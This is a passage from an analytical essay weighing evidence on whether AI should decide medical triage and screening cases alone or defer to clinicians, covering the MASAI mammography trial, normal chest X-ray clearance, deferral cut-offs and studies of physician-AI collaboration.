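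The essay cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that fits this pattern, in which people improved the results of weaker systems and worsened those of stronger ones. But the condition gives every error the same weight, which makes little sense in triage. Suppose a dermatologist reviews only the patients whom the AI would discharge. She may keep some of them on the pathway unnecessarily, but she cannot miss a cancer that the AI alone would have caught, because the AI would have discharged them all. Her review could lower overall accuracy and still be worthwhile if it found enough cancers to justify the extra assessments.

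Emanuel and colleagues expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skills, as endoscopists who worked with AI reportedly have. If they are right, a clinician's review will become a weaker safeguard the longer a service uses AI. Emanuel concedes to Southwick that hospitals will still need capable doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes computers offline, but he doesn't explain how those doctors would maintain their skills.

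According to epocrates, the authors make an exception for radiology, where they think AI and physicians work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. This is consistent with their general rule, but it means they have to show separately for each task that AI is better. Most of their evidence concerns language models, so it has little bearing on image classifiers such as DERM.

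### The forecast and the authors' interests

Emanuel and colleagues predict that superior autonomous AI "will likely be ready" for real cognitive tasks in some, perhaps many, clinical workflows by 2030. Emanuel and Baker-Butler repeated the forecast in September under a less cautious headline, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026). Some English hospitals already use autonomous AI for a narrow task, letting DERM discharge patients without a clinician's review. The forecast is bolder for systems that would question a patient, order tests and choose a treatment. Even if such systems are good enough by 2030, Emanuel doesn't expect them to be widely used until regulation, liability for mistakes and payment are settled.

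The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. They also report a few studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including in diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. But they set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. As epocrates points out, newer models have also replaced the ones in the studies that favour the authors' case. That is a somewhat smaller problem, because if an older model beat physicians, its successor probably would too, whereas an older model's failure may be weak evidence about current models.

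Two of the four authors have a direct commercial interest. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides virtual primary care, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings. Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. The AMA also has a stake, since it represents the physicians whose role is in question. Curai has not adopted the model the essay favours. In a co-written essay calling for experiments with AI in control, Vinod Khosla discloses that he has invested in a primary care start-up, co-founded by his son, where doctors supervise AI assistants.

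### Simulated patients and real ones

Wachter and his critics disagree most directly about whether AI can get the facts it needs from a patient. In their reply to Wachter, Emanuel and Baker-Butler reject the Oxford study because its participants described someone else's illness to the AI. In one case, a participant described a patient's worst headache ever as a bad headache. They argue that someone who had the headache would not have understated it.

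They rely instead on AMIE, whose questions physicians rated more favourably than those of human doctors. For taking a past medical history, 85% of AMIE's ratings were favourable, against 50% of the doctors'. For asking about medication, the figures were 68% and 45%. But the patients in that study were actors who, like the participants in the Oxford study, were describing illnesses they did not have. If this is a reason to discount the Oxford result, it also weakens the evidence from AMIE.

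Their stronger evidence is Zeltzer's study of 461 real patients. An AI interviewed each patient in a structured online chat and recommended treatment, and then a physician with access to the recommendation saw the patient. Judges rated the AI's recommendations better overall than the physicians' final ones. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists several weaknesses. The patients attended a virtual urgent care service with simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary, and the judges were not blinded. In 21% of cases, the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation. The physicians also may not have read the AI's advice, so the study is weak evidence that physicians made good recommendations worse.

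In June 2026, Nature published two studies of AI that carries out longer stretches of care. Jakob Kather and colleagues built MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), an agent that works in an isolated electronic health record. It interviews a patient, orders tests and proposes treatment. According to Nature Asia, its test menu has more than 85,000 options. The researchers gave it 574 past emergency department cases covering eight diagnoses. A second AI played each patient, using answers from the clinical notes.

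Ten physicians worked through 311 of the cases for comparison. Their diagnostic accuracy was 78.1%, while MIRA's was 87.8%. The physicians requested 38.3% of the relevant procedures. MIRA requested 53.5%, still omitting nearly half. The physicians came from internal medicine, radiology and haemato-oncology (the treatment of blood diseases and cancer), so the study does not show how MIRA compares with emergency specialists.

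The other study, by Mike Schaekermann and colleagues at Google, extended AMIE from diagnosis to managing a patient's care over several visits. *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* (Topol, 2026) describes both systems as a move from narrow help with diagnosis to complete care plans. AMIE's widely quoted scores for questioning patients come from the study published in 2025 and do not measure how well it manages care over time.

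With simulated patients, researchers can give the AI and the physicians identical cases, compare their decisions with a known diagnosis, and let both make dangerous mistakes without hurting anyone. But MIRA's simulated patients could report only what somebody had already written in the notes. A clinician had done much of the work of finding out what mattered, which Wachter doubts AI can yet do alone. The simulated answers came from discharge summaries, which hospitals usually write for people they have admitted, so the study provides little evidence about how often MIRA would send a well person for unnecessary care. Simulations also cannot show whether real patients would follow the advice or recover.

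Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center similarly cautions in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) that both models are research systems not yet used in hospitals. MIRA's developers tested the agent working alone but describe an assistive role for it. TU Dresden's announcement of the study presented it as a "co-pilot" for routine tasks.

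### When no specialist is available

Another argument for autonomous AI is that where specialists are scarce, the alternative may be a long wait or no assessment at all. This argument does not depend on the AI being better than a specialist.

Suppose 1,000 people in a region develop a suspicious mole each year. Sixty have cancer, and the only dermatology clinic can see 400 people. If the clinic sees them in order of arrival, it will reach about 24 of those with cancer, and the other 36 will still be waiting at the end of the year. Now suppose that an AI with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70% chooses who goes. It flags 339 people, and the clinic has room for all of them. They include 57 of the people with cancer, but the AI wrongly clears the other three.

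This AI helps the clinic find 33 more cancers than it would alone. A dermatologist who saw everyone and missed nothing would find three more than the AI does. If the clinic saw people in order of arrival, it would have to see 950 of the 1,000 to match the AI.

The example somewhat overstates the AI's benefit, because GPs already sort patients and most clinics do better than seeing them in order of arrival. Most of the gain also comes from seeing the right people first, which does not require the AI to discharge anyone. The clinic could see everyone the AI flagged and then use its 61 remaining appointments for people the AI had cleared. But if another 1,000 people arrive the next year, many of those at the back of the queue will never be seen. The clinic will in effect have discharged them without advice on what to watch for.

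The argument also assumes that the AI works as well in the places that most need it as in those where researchers tested it. Data on how DERM performs on black and brown skin are still limited, so a country with few dermatologists and mostly dark-skinned patients would be relying on it where there is the least evidence. Finding more cancers also helps only if patients can get treatment.

Both sides could accept AI alone for patients who would otherwise get no assessment, but they disagree about whether it is worse than care from a physician who uses AI. Wachter calls AI-only care the "economy class" of medicine and puts AI-aided physicians in the highest tier. Emanuel and colleagues think AI alone will provide the best care, so they would offer it even to patients who could easily see a doctor. Most respondents in the survey that Walton and colleagues cite preferred a computer to a wait of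 weeks, but they might choose differently if there were no wait.

### Where the two sides part

The two sides weigh errors differently. Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare AI with the mistakes doctors already make, which they estimate at about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, although Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows the exact rate. He also accepts that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. If a service considers a cancer missed by software twice as bad as one missed by a dermatologist, it would prefer the software only if it missed fewer than half as many cancers, all else being equal. A service that considers the two equally bad would adopt the software much sooner.

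They also disagree about whether a clinician's review helps. Wachter and Emanuel both accept that doctors sometimes make good AI advice worse, so the dispute is over how often and in which tasks. Whether review helps depends on how many of the AI's errors the clinician catches and how many of its good decisions the clinician reverses. Services can measure both if they record the AI's and the clinician's decisions separately and then establish the patient's true diagnosis.

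The benefit to non-specialists is uncertain too. If AI helped a nurse or GP make referral decisions almost as well as a specialist, patients could get much of the benefit of scarce expertise without an autonomous system. The case for letting the AI decide would be stronger if non-specialists ignored its good advice and weaker if they followed its bad advice. The comparisons in the JAMA essay are mostly between AI and physicians, so they don't show how much a nurse with AI could achieve.

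People also disagree about how broad a task AI can safely take on. According to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, Wachter's book *A Giant Leap* sorts uses of AI by feasibility and risk, and rates diagnosis as high in risk and low in feasibility. *Beyond autonomy* argues that autonomous systems do well at narrow tasks but have difficulty with context, unusual cases and value judgments. Emanuel and colleagues expect AI to manage much broader tasks. A system that clears certain harmless moles needs far less evidence than one that handles any patient who walks into an emergency department, and success with moles does not show that AI can handle emergency patients.

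Finally, both sides agree that liability is unsettled. The AMA and Ackerson cite the need for someone to answer for harm as a reason to leave the decision with a clinician. Emanuel treats liability as a practical problem for lawmakers, regulators and insurers to solve, and the US Food and Drug Administration has raised the possibility of assessing some medical AI much as physicians are assessed. Until liability is settled, a hospital that removes the clinician's review may make better decisions and still not know who would have to compensate a patient whose cancer the software missed.

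## Dividing cases between AI and clinicians

Some researchers would let AI decide the cases it handles reliably and pass the rest to a clinician. Louis Lind Plesner, of the radiology department at Herlev and Gentofte Hospital in Copenhagen, told the Radiological Society of North America that AI can rule out disease on many chest X-rays and provide "an autonomous normal report without a human in-the-loop". Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, argue that radiologists' time could then go "to cases that need their expertise". They put the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30% and estimate that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report.

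In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) give the general principle of assigning each part of a task to "whichever team member is the best" for it. This is difficult to apply because it requires knowing whether the AI or the clinician will do better on a given patient before anyone has established the diagnosis.

### Two cut-offs

In the full version of this arrangement, the AI gives each patient a risk score. It automatically clears patients who score below a lower cut-off, urgently refers those above an upper cut-off, and defers those in between to a clinician. Many systems use only the lower cut-off, including software that discharges patients with harmless skin lesions and software that reports normal chest X-rays.

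One rule can set both cut-offs. The AI should decide a case when

AI's expected loss < clinician's expected loss + cost of review

The expected loss of a decision is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the harm the error would do. Suppose a service counts an unnecessary referral as one unit of harm and a missed cancer as 32, the ratio implied by England's 3% referral threshold. If a patient's probability of cancer is p, clearing her has an expected loss of 32p, and referring her has an expected loss of 1 − p.

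Suppose a dermatologist reviewing photographs catches 90% of cancers and wrongly refers 20% of harmless moles, and each review adds 0.1 units of loss. The expected loss from deferring to her is 32p × 0.1 for missed cancers, plus (1 − p) × 0.2 for unnecessary referrals, plus 0.1 for the review. The table applies these invented figures to three patients.

| Probability of cancer | AI clears | AI refers | Dermatologist decides | Lowest loss |
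|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.32 | AI clears |
| 4% | 1.28 | 0.96 | 0.42 | Defer |
| 30% | 9.60 | 0.70 | 1.20 | AI refers |

Solving for p gives a lower cut-off of about 1% and an upper one of 17.5%. Without a dermatologist, the AI would need only one cut-off, at 3%, so the option of deferring protects patients on either side of that threshold.

The cut-offs depend on the cost of review. If dermatologists were so scarce that a review cost half a unit, the AI would decide every case below 2.4% or above 7.5%, and at a cost of about 0.68 units it would never defer.

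They also depend on how accurate the clinician is with similar patients. The dermatologist in the example wrongly refers a fifth of harmless moles, but she might wrongly refer only 2% of the safest-looking ones. Her expected loss for the first patient would then fall to 0.14, slightly less than the AI's, so the AI should defer to her. A hospital that knows only its dermatologists' average accuracy could easily set the lower cut-off too high.

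### Learning when to defer

The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer is much older than medical AI. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) traces it to work by Chow in 1970, which set a penalty for declining and calculated when declining was still the better choice. Such a classifier declines based only on its own uncertainty. But an AI with low confidence in its reading of a blurred X-ray should perhaps still decide if radiologists do no better than chance on such films, and one with fairly high confidence should defer if radiologists almost never get that kind of case wrong.

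Learning to defer takes the clinician's accuracy into account. Madras and colleagues (2018) proposed it as a way to make the combined decisions of a model and a person more accurate and fairer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) framed the problem as training two components together, a predictor that makes the diagnosis and a rejector that determines whether to use that diagnosis or refer the case to the clinician. The rejector learns from past cases in which the clinician's decision and the correct diagnosis are both known.

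CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google DeepMind and its collaborators published in 2023, applied this approach to existing medical AI. Without changing the diagnostic model, it used the model's scores, the clinicians' decisions and the eventual diagnoses to learn the range of scores in which clinicians had done better. In a retrospective analysis of British mammograms, it would have produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

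*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) describes a rejector that can let the AI decide, defer to a radiologist, or defer and show the radiologist the AI's findings. Sun, Strong and Noble tested it on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help, looking for 14 possible findings. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI 92.3%. With the rejector choosing among the three, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the AI deferred 38.2% of decisions. A rejector without the third option did no better than the AI alone.

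The three options were almost equally accurate on average, but dividing cases among them produced a large gain because they were good at different findings. The rejector reached 97.5% when given only the finding in question, and adding the image did not help. It seems to have learned which option to use for each finding, and much less about which patients were difficult.

The result is also some way from clinical use. The radiologists had read different combinations of films, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into one imaginary reader. A hospital would have to defer to whichever radiologist was on duty. The method also did well on two larger sets of X-rays, but for those the researchers simulated both the AI's answers and those of the radiologists it guided. Accuracy also counts a missed pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and a false alarm as equal errors, whereas the rule above would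 weigh them differently.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in south-west Sweden tested dividing work by risk score. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to reading by two radiologists, which is normal in European screening programmes, or to AI-supported screening, in which software used a risk score to set the number of radiologists who read each scan (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

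In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. Readers could see the score from the start. For scans that scored 8 or more, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas, but they were instructed to do so only at the end of the reading. For roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, they were instructed to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI therefore allocated readers autonomously, but a radiologist still made every decision about recall.

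Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
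| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. They recalled 83 more women, of whom 76 had cancer, so false alarms barely changed. Few changes to a screening programme reduce missed diagnoses without increasing false alarms or workload.

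The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial showed that AI-supported screening did not raise the rate by more than 20%, the margin the researchers had set in advance, but it did not show that AI lowered the rate.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference of 11, while screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. Two random groups of this size should have nearly the same number of cancers, so most of the extra cancers found in the AI group probably had counterparts in the control group that were still undetected two years later. Earlier treatment may help some of the women with these extra diagnoses, but others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them. For those women the diagnosis itself is a harm, and the count of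 false alarms does not include it.

The evidence from the types of cancer is mixed. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the grade that usually grows most slowly. But the AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group, and there was no increase in low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts.

MASAI gives little support to automatically recalling women above a certain AI score. The software gave its top score of 10 to 3,800 women, 7.2% of the group, while radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the group. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would therefore have brought back more than three times as many women. Even among the scans with the very highest scores, radiologists recalled only 38.9%. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need to keep the final decision on recall to keep false alarms low.

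The trial had no group in which the AI cleared women without a radiologist, so it cannot show whether low-risk scans needed even the one radiologist who read them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports closer evidence from another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did (confidence interval 93% to 104%). Radiologists read the same women's scans in that study, so they could still flag a woman whom the AI would have cleared.

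### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are the most common imaging test, and many are normal, so they are an obvious candidate for automatic clearance. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial system on 63,083 adult X-rays at five NHS sites over twelve months. In this silent trial, the AI processed the images as they arrived, but its output did not affect anyone's care. The researchers compared its output with the radiologists' reports, and experts reviewed the disagreements.

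The AI classed 12,422 X-rays, about 20%, as normal, and the other 80% would still have gone to a radiologist. It flagged 97% of abnormal films (its sensitivity) but cleared only 35% of the films that radiologists had called normal (its specificity). After discarding 412 cases that the report-labelling software had mislabelled, experts found 31 clinically significant misses, most of which involved subtle or overlapping lesions.

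Storey and colleagues express this as a miss rate of 0.05% of all 63,083 films. But only the patients whom the AI would have cleared were at risk, and among them the rate was 0.25%, or one in 400. The AI would therefore have saved about 400 readings for each significant finding it missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologists would do with the time and how many significant findings they miss themselves. The trial could not fully measure the radiologists' misses, because the experts reviewed only disagreements.

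Another product, ChestLink from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gave a similar result. It has European approval to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. In a study described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays, equal to 26.5% of those clinicians had called normal. There were 15 clinically significant disagreements, or about one in 650 clearances.

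Other studies report much larger savings. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven studies in which the share of films cleared ranged from 15% to 99.8%, and concluded that such systems are "ready to be implemented in clinical practice". But the share cleared means little by itself. The 99.8% figure comes from an Indian study of about a million X-rays, very few of them abnormal, in which the AI missed a third of the abnormal films (1,011 of 3,033).

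Only two of the eleven studies were prospective. One was the reviewers' own study in Moscow, where the AI cleared 54.8% of 575,549 screening films, missed 290 abnormal ones and raised no false alarms. Specificity ranged from 28% to 98% in hospital patients and was 48% in a Korean study of health screening. A hospital's results are likely to be closer to those of Storey and colleagues than to those from Moscow.

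Clearing an X-ray is also a narrower decision than clearing a patient. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the request form can recommend the scan, but software that analyses only the image cannot. British rules on medical radiation currently require a person to sign off the report. A hospital there could therefore use the AI to move apparently normal X-rays down the queue, as Storey and colleagues suggest, but not to issue reports alone.

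### Confident mistakes

Deferral to a clinician protects patients only when the AI's score indicates that the AI might be wrong. If the AI gives a tumour a very low score, it clears the patient, and no clinician has a reason to look.

Such cases are common in mammography. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined the scores that two versions of one program gave to scans from women with breast cancer. Only about 45% of interval cancers received the top score of 10 with either version. Under MASAI's rules, one radiologist would have read the other 55%. With automatic clearance, no radiologist would have read the scans with the lowest scores. Some of these cancers would have been too small to see on the earlier scan, so a second reader could not have caught them all.

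A stricter cut-off reduces confident mistakes if accuracy rises with confidence. Doku uses the term "inversion zone" for a range of scores where it does not, and recommends that services check for one using cases new to the model before letting it decide anything. He tested a model that assigned each of 10,000 hospital encounters to one of 12 care pathways. Its accuracy rose steadily, from 23% in the least confident band to 94% in the most confident, so deferral worked as intended. But to reach 98.6% accuracy on the encounters it decided, the model had to defer the other 99.1%.

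Services can look for confident mistakes by having radiologists read a random sample of cleared films, as Nash and colleagues propose. But significant misses are so rare that a sample may not show clearly when the AI gets worse. If radiologists at the five NHS sites had checked a tenth of the films that the AI called normal, they would have read 1,242 in a year and found about three significant misses. If the AI had missed twice as many, they would have found about six, and a service could easily attribute the increase to chance.

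### Scores that change their meaning

A cut-off also has to keep selecting the same kind of patients after a hospital sets it. As with DERM, a software update can change which patients it selects. The newer version of the mammography program gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, so the same cut-off would send a different group of women to double reading. Even without an update, scores may be distributed differently in a new population. The developer had calibrated Transpara to give each score to about a tenth of scans, but in MASAI only 7.2% received a 10.

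Changes in patients or equipment can do more damage, because they may affect the confidence score and the diagnosis differently. Doku showed this with film ratings. He trained a model on people's early ratings, tested it on their later ones, and measured confidence by how much past data the model had about each person and film. Deferring the least certain 10% of predictions slightly reduced the average error on the rest, from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but deferring 25% increased it to 1.035. The model was most confident where it had plenty of data, but those data were out of date because tastes had changed.

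A hospital that replaces its X-ray machines or starts to see a different group of patients could have the same problem. When Doku instead measured confidence by whether five versions of the model agreed, the error fell almost continuously as he set more predictions aside. Checking for agreement would be a sensible safeguard in a clinic, though it may not work as well for X-rays as for films.

### The cases left for clinicians

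Nash and colleagues worry that once the easy films are gone, radiologists will be left with mostly complex cases, which are more tiring and may lead to more errors. Radiologists who rarely see a normal film may also become less confident about calling one normal, and trainees would have fewer chances to learn what normal looks like.

How serious this is depends on how many films the AI clears. In the trial by Storey and colleagues, the AI would have modestly raised the share of abnormal films, from about 47% of all films to 57% of those left for radiologists. In the Moscow study, every film left for radiologists was abnormal, so anyone who worked only from that list would never see a normal one.

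The mix of cases can also change how a clinician decides. MASAI used this deliberately by showing radiologists the risk scores, so that they would be quicker to dismiss doubtful findings on low-risk scans and slower on high-risk ones. If an AI passes only suspicious cases to clinicians, the same tendency could lead them to refer more patients unnecessarily.

This is a problem for the deferral rule, which depends on an estimate of the clinicians' errors. A hospital would normally make that estimate before introducing the AI, when its clinicians were reading an ordinary mix of cases. Their accuracy may change afterwards, and the hospital will have no new clinical decisions on the patients the AI clears, so it cannot easily tell whether the lower cut-off is still right.

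Nash and colleagues suggest returning a random selection of normal films to radiologists' lists. If the five NHS sites returned a tenth of these films, the share of films radiologists no longer had to read would fall only from about 20% to 18%. The returned films could be used for audit and teaching, and would provide new evidence of how radiologists perform on cases the AI would otherwise decide alone.

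## Whether a clinician's review makes AI decisions more accurate

A clinician who reviews an AI's decisions will correct some mistakes and introduce others. Emanuel argues that doctors usually make a superior AI's decisions worse, but he counts every mistake equally. A triage service needs to know both whether review identifies more of the sick patients and whether it spares more of the well ones unnecessary referrals, because it can do one without the other.

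### The review condition

Let s be the AI's sensitivity. A reviewer catches a share c of the cancers the AI misses, and wrongly overturns a share o of the cancers it correctly flags. After her review, the share of cancers found is

s(1 − o) + (1 − s)c

which is higher than s only if

(1 − s)c > s·o

Suppose 60 patients have cancer and the AI has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 57 and misses three. A reviewer who catches 60% of the misses finds 1.8 more cancers on average. Her review increases the total number detected only if she wrongly dismisses fewer than 1.8 of the 57 flagged cancers, or about 3.2%. If she wrongly dismisses one in 20, the total falls from 57 to about 56.

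The table shows the value that o must stay below for review to raise sensitivity.

| AI sensitivity | Reviewer catches 30% of misses | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 95% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

As Emanuel argues, the reviewer has less room for error as the AI improves. But the same algebra applies to specificity, where many systems have much more room for improvement. If the AI has a specificity of 70% and the reviewer dismisses half of its false alarms, specificity falls only if she wrongly refers more than about 21% of the patients it correctly cleared. Reviewing such an AI is therefore more likely to reduce unnecessary referrals than missed diagnoses.

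### Letting the reviewer change only one kind of decision

A service can prevent review from lowering sensitivity by letting the reviewer add referrals but not cancel them. Then o is zero, and sensitivity after review is s + (1 − s)c, which cannot be lower than s. Specificity can only stay the same or fall, because any referral the reviewer adds for a healthy patient is unnecessary.

Among 1,000 urgent skin referrals, an AI with a specificity of 70% correctly clears 658 of the 940 people without cancer. If a reviewer refers a tenth of those 658 people, specificity falls to 63%. The review adds about 66 unnecessary assessments and finds 1.8 cancers the AI missed, or roughly 37 unnecessary assessments per cancer found. Second readers of skin lesions in England also review the AI's discharges, but they overturned a much larger share of them.

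If the clinician sees only the patients whom the AI flags, the effects reverse. She can cancel unnecessary referrals, but she can't find a cancer that the AI cleared, and any cancer she wrongly dismisses lowers sensitivity. Hospitals that use DERM without a second read work this way. Because a clinician reviews cases under both arrangements, readers can't tell from a hospital's claim of human oversight alone whether that oversight protects patients from missed cancers.

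### The meta-analysis of 106 experiments

Emanuel and colleagues base part of their case on a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to measure how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The results are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better.

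| Combination compared with | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with AI 90%.

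Few of these experiments resemble triage. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or people doing small paid tasks online. Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether eleven features of the experiments affected the result, but medical setting was not one of them, so they give no separate estimate for medicine. Many of the experiments also measured only overall accuracy, although the researchers acknowledge that including people may be worthwhile where they prevent rare, very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

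In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22), but the confidence interval was wide, from −0.42 to 0.87. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence against dividing cases between AI and clinicians.

The participants may also have had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the same 74 papers and finds that most of the research omitted features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback, though the evidence for a difference was tentative. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with better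 results when people also got feedback and worse results when they didn't. A dermatologist who agrees with an AI's decision to discharge a patient rarely gets such feedback, because the patient doesn't have a biopsy.

### Shared evidence and misplaced trust

A second opinion helps most when it draws on evidence that the first did not. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically for yes-or-no questions whose two answers are equally likely. In the model, overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap counts the shared evidence twice.

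Suppose a clinician alone is right 84% of the time and an AI 76%. By the model's formula, she will be right 89% of the time with the AI's help if their evidence is entirely separate and she gives the AI's advice the right weight. If she already has all of the AI's evidence but treats its advice as new, her accuracy falls from 84% to 83%. The overlap in evidence is probably large when a dermatologist reviews the same photograph of a mole as the AI, and smaller when she can examine the patient or ask whether the mole has changed.

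People can also trust AI too little. Kong and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 643 people used one of two language models to help them answer multiple-choice questions, none of which were about real patients. This help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's advice only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o, the stronger model, was more accurate alone than people were when using it.

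Radiologists seem to do the same. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School on a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI separated abnormal from normal films better than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its output did not improve their accuracy on average. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias. A reviewer with this tendency catches more of the AI's mistakes but also reverses more of its correct decisions, which raises both c and o.

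### 92% alone, 76% with physicians

The most widely quoted evidence that doctors make AI perform worse comes from a trial of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. According to epocrates, a JAMA essay by Emanuel and colleagues cites median scores of 92% for the model alone and 76% for physicians using it.

For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 American physicians in November and December 2023. They randomly assigned half to use ChatGPT with GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half to use only the usual resources. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases, adapted from real patients and chosen to avoid simple diagnoses. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due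 to chance.

The 92% came from a secondary analysis in which a researcher ran the six cases through GPT-4 three times, for a total of 18 answers. GPT-4 scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without AI, but the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 points.

Physicians in the trial's AI group could ask the chatbot whatever they liked, but nobody gave them the model's completed answer to approve or change, so the trial did not test a clinician's review of an AI decision. The researchers had also refined the prompt that produced the model's 92%, while the physicians wrote their own prompts. Some physicians may never have seen an answer as good as the model's, so the gap between its 92% and their 76% is weak evidence of how a clinician's review affects accuracy.

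The score also measured much more than the decision. Graders awarded up to 19 points per case, only four of them for the final diagnosis and next steps. Most of the others were for listing findings for and against each possible diagnosis, a task that suits a language model better than a physician with an hour for six cases. Goh and colleagues warned against taking their results as support for autonomous diagnosis, because clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts of each case.

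### Whose opinion comes first

Many of the same researchers ran a second trial to see whether a better arrangement would help (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, npj Digital Medicine, 2026). They used the same six cases and scoring, and gave 70 American physicians a customised GPT-4 that analysed each case, compared its analysis with the physician's, and listed where the two agreed and disagreed.

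The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered alone, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

The AI-second group scored 75% on average before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards, while the AI-first group scored 85%. The AI alone scored 87% or 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures is used, and was not significantly better than physicians working with it. Access to a chatbot had barely helped in the first trial, so the structured comparison probably made a difference. But some of the AI-second group's improvement may have come from looking at each case again, and the trial had no group that took a second look without AI.

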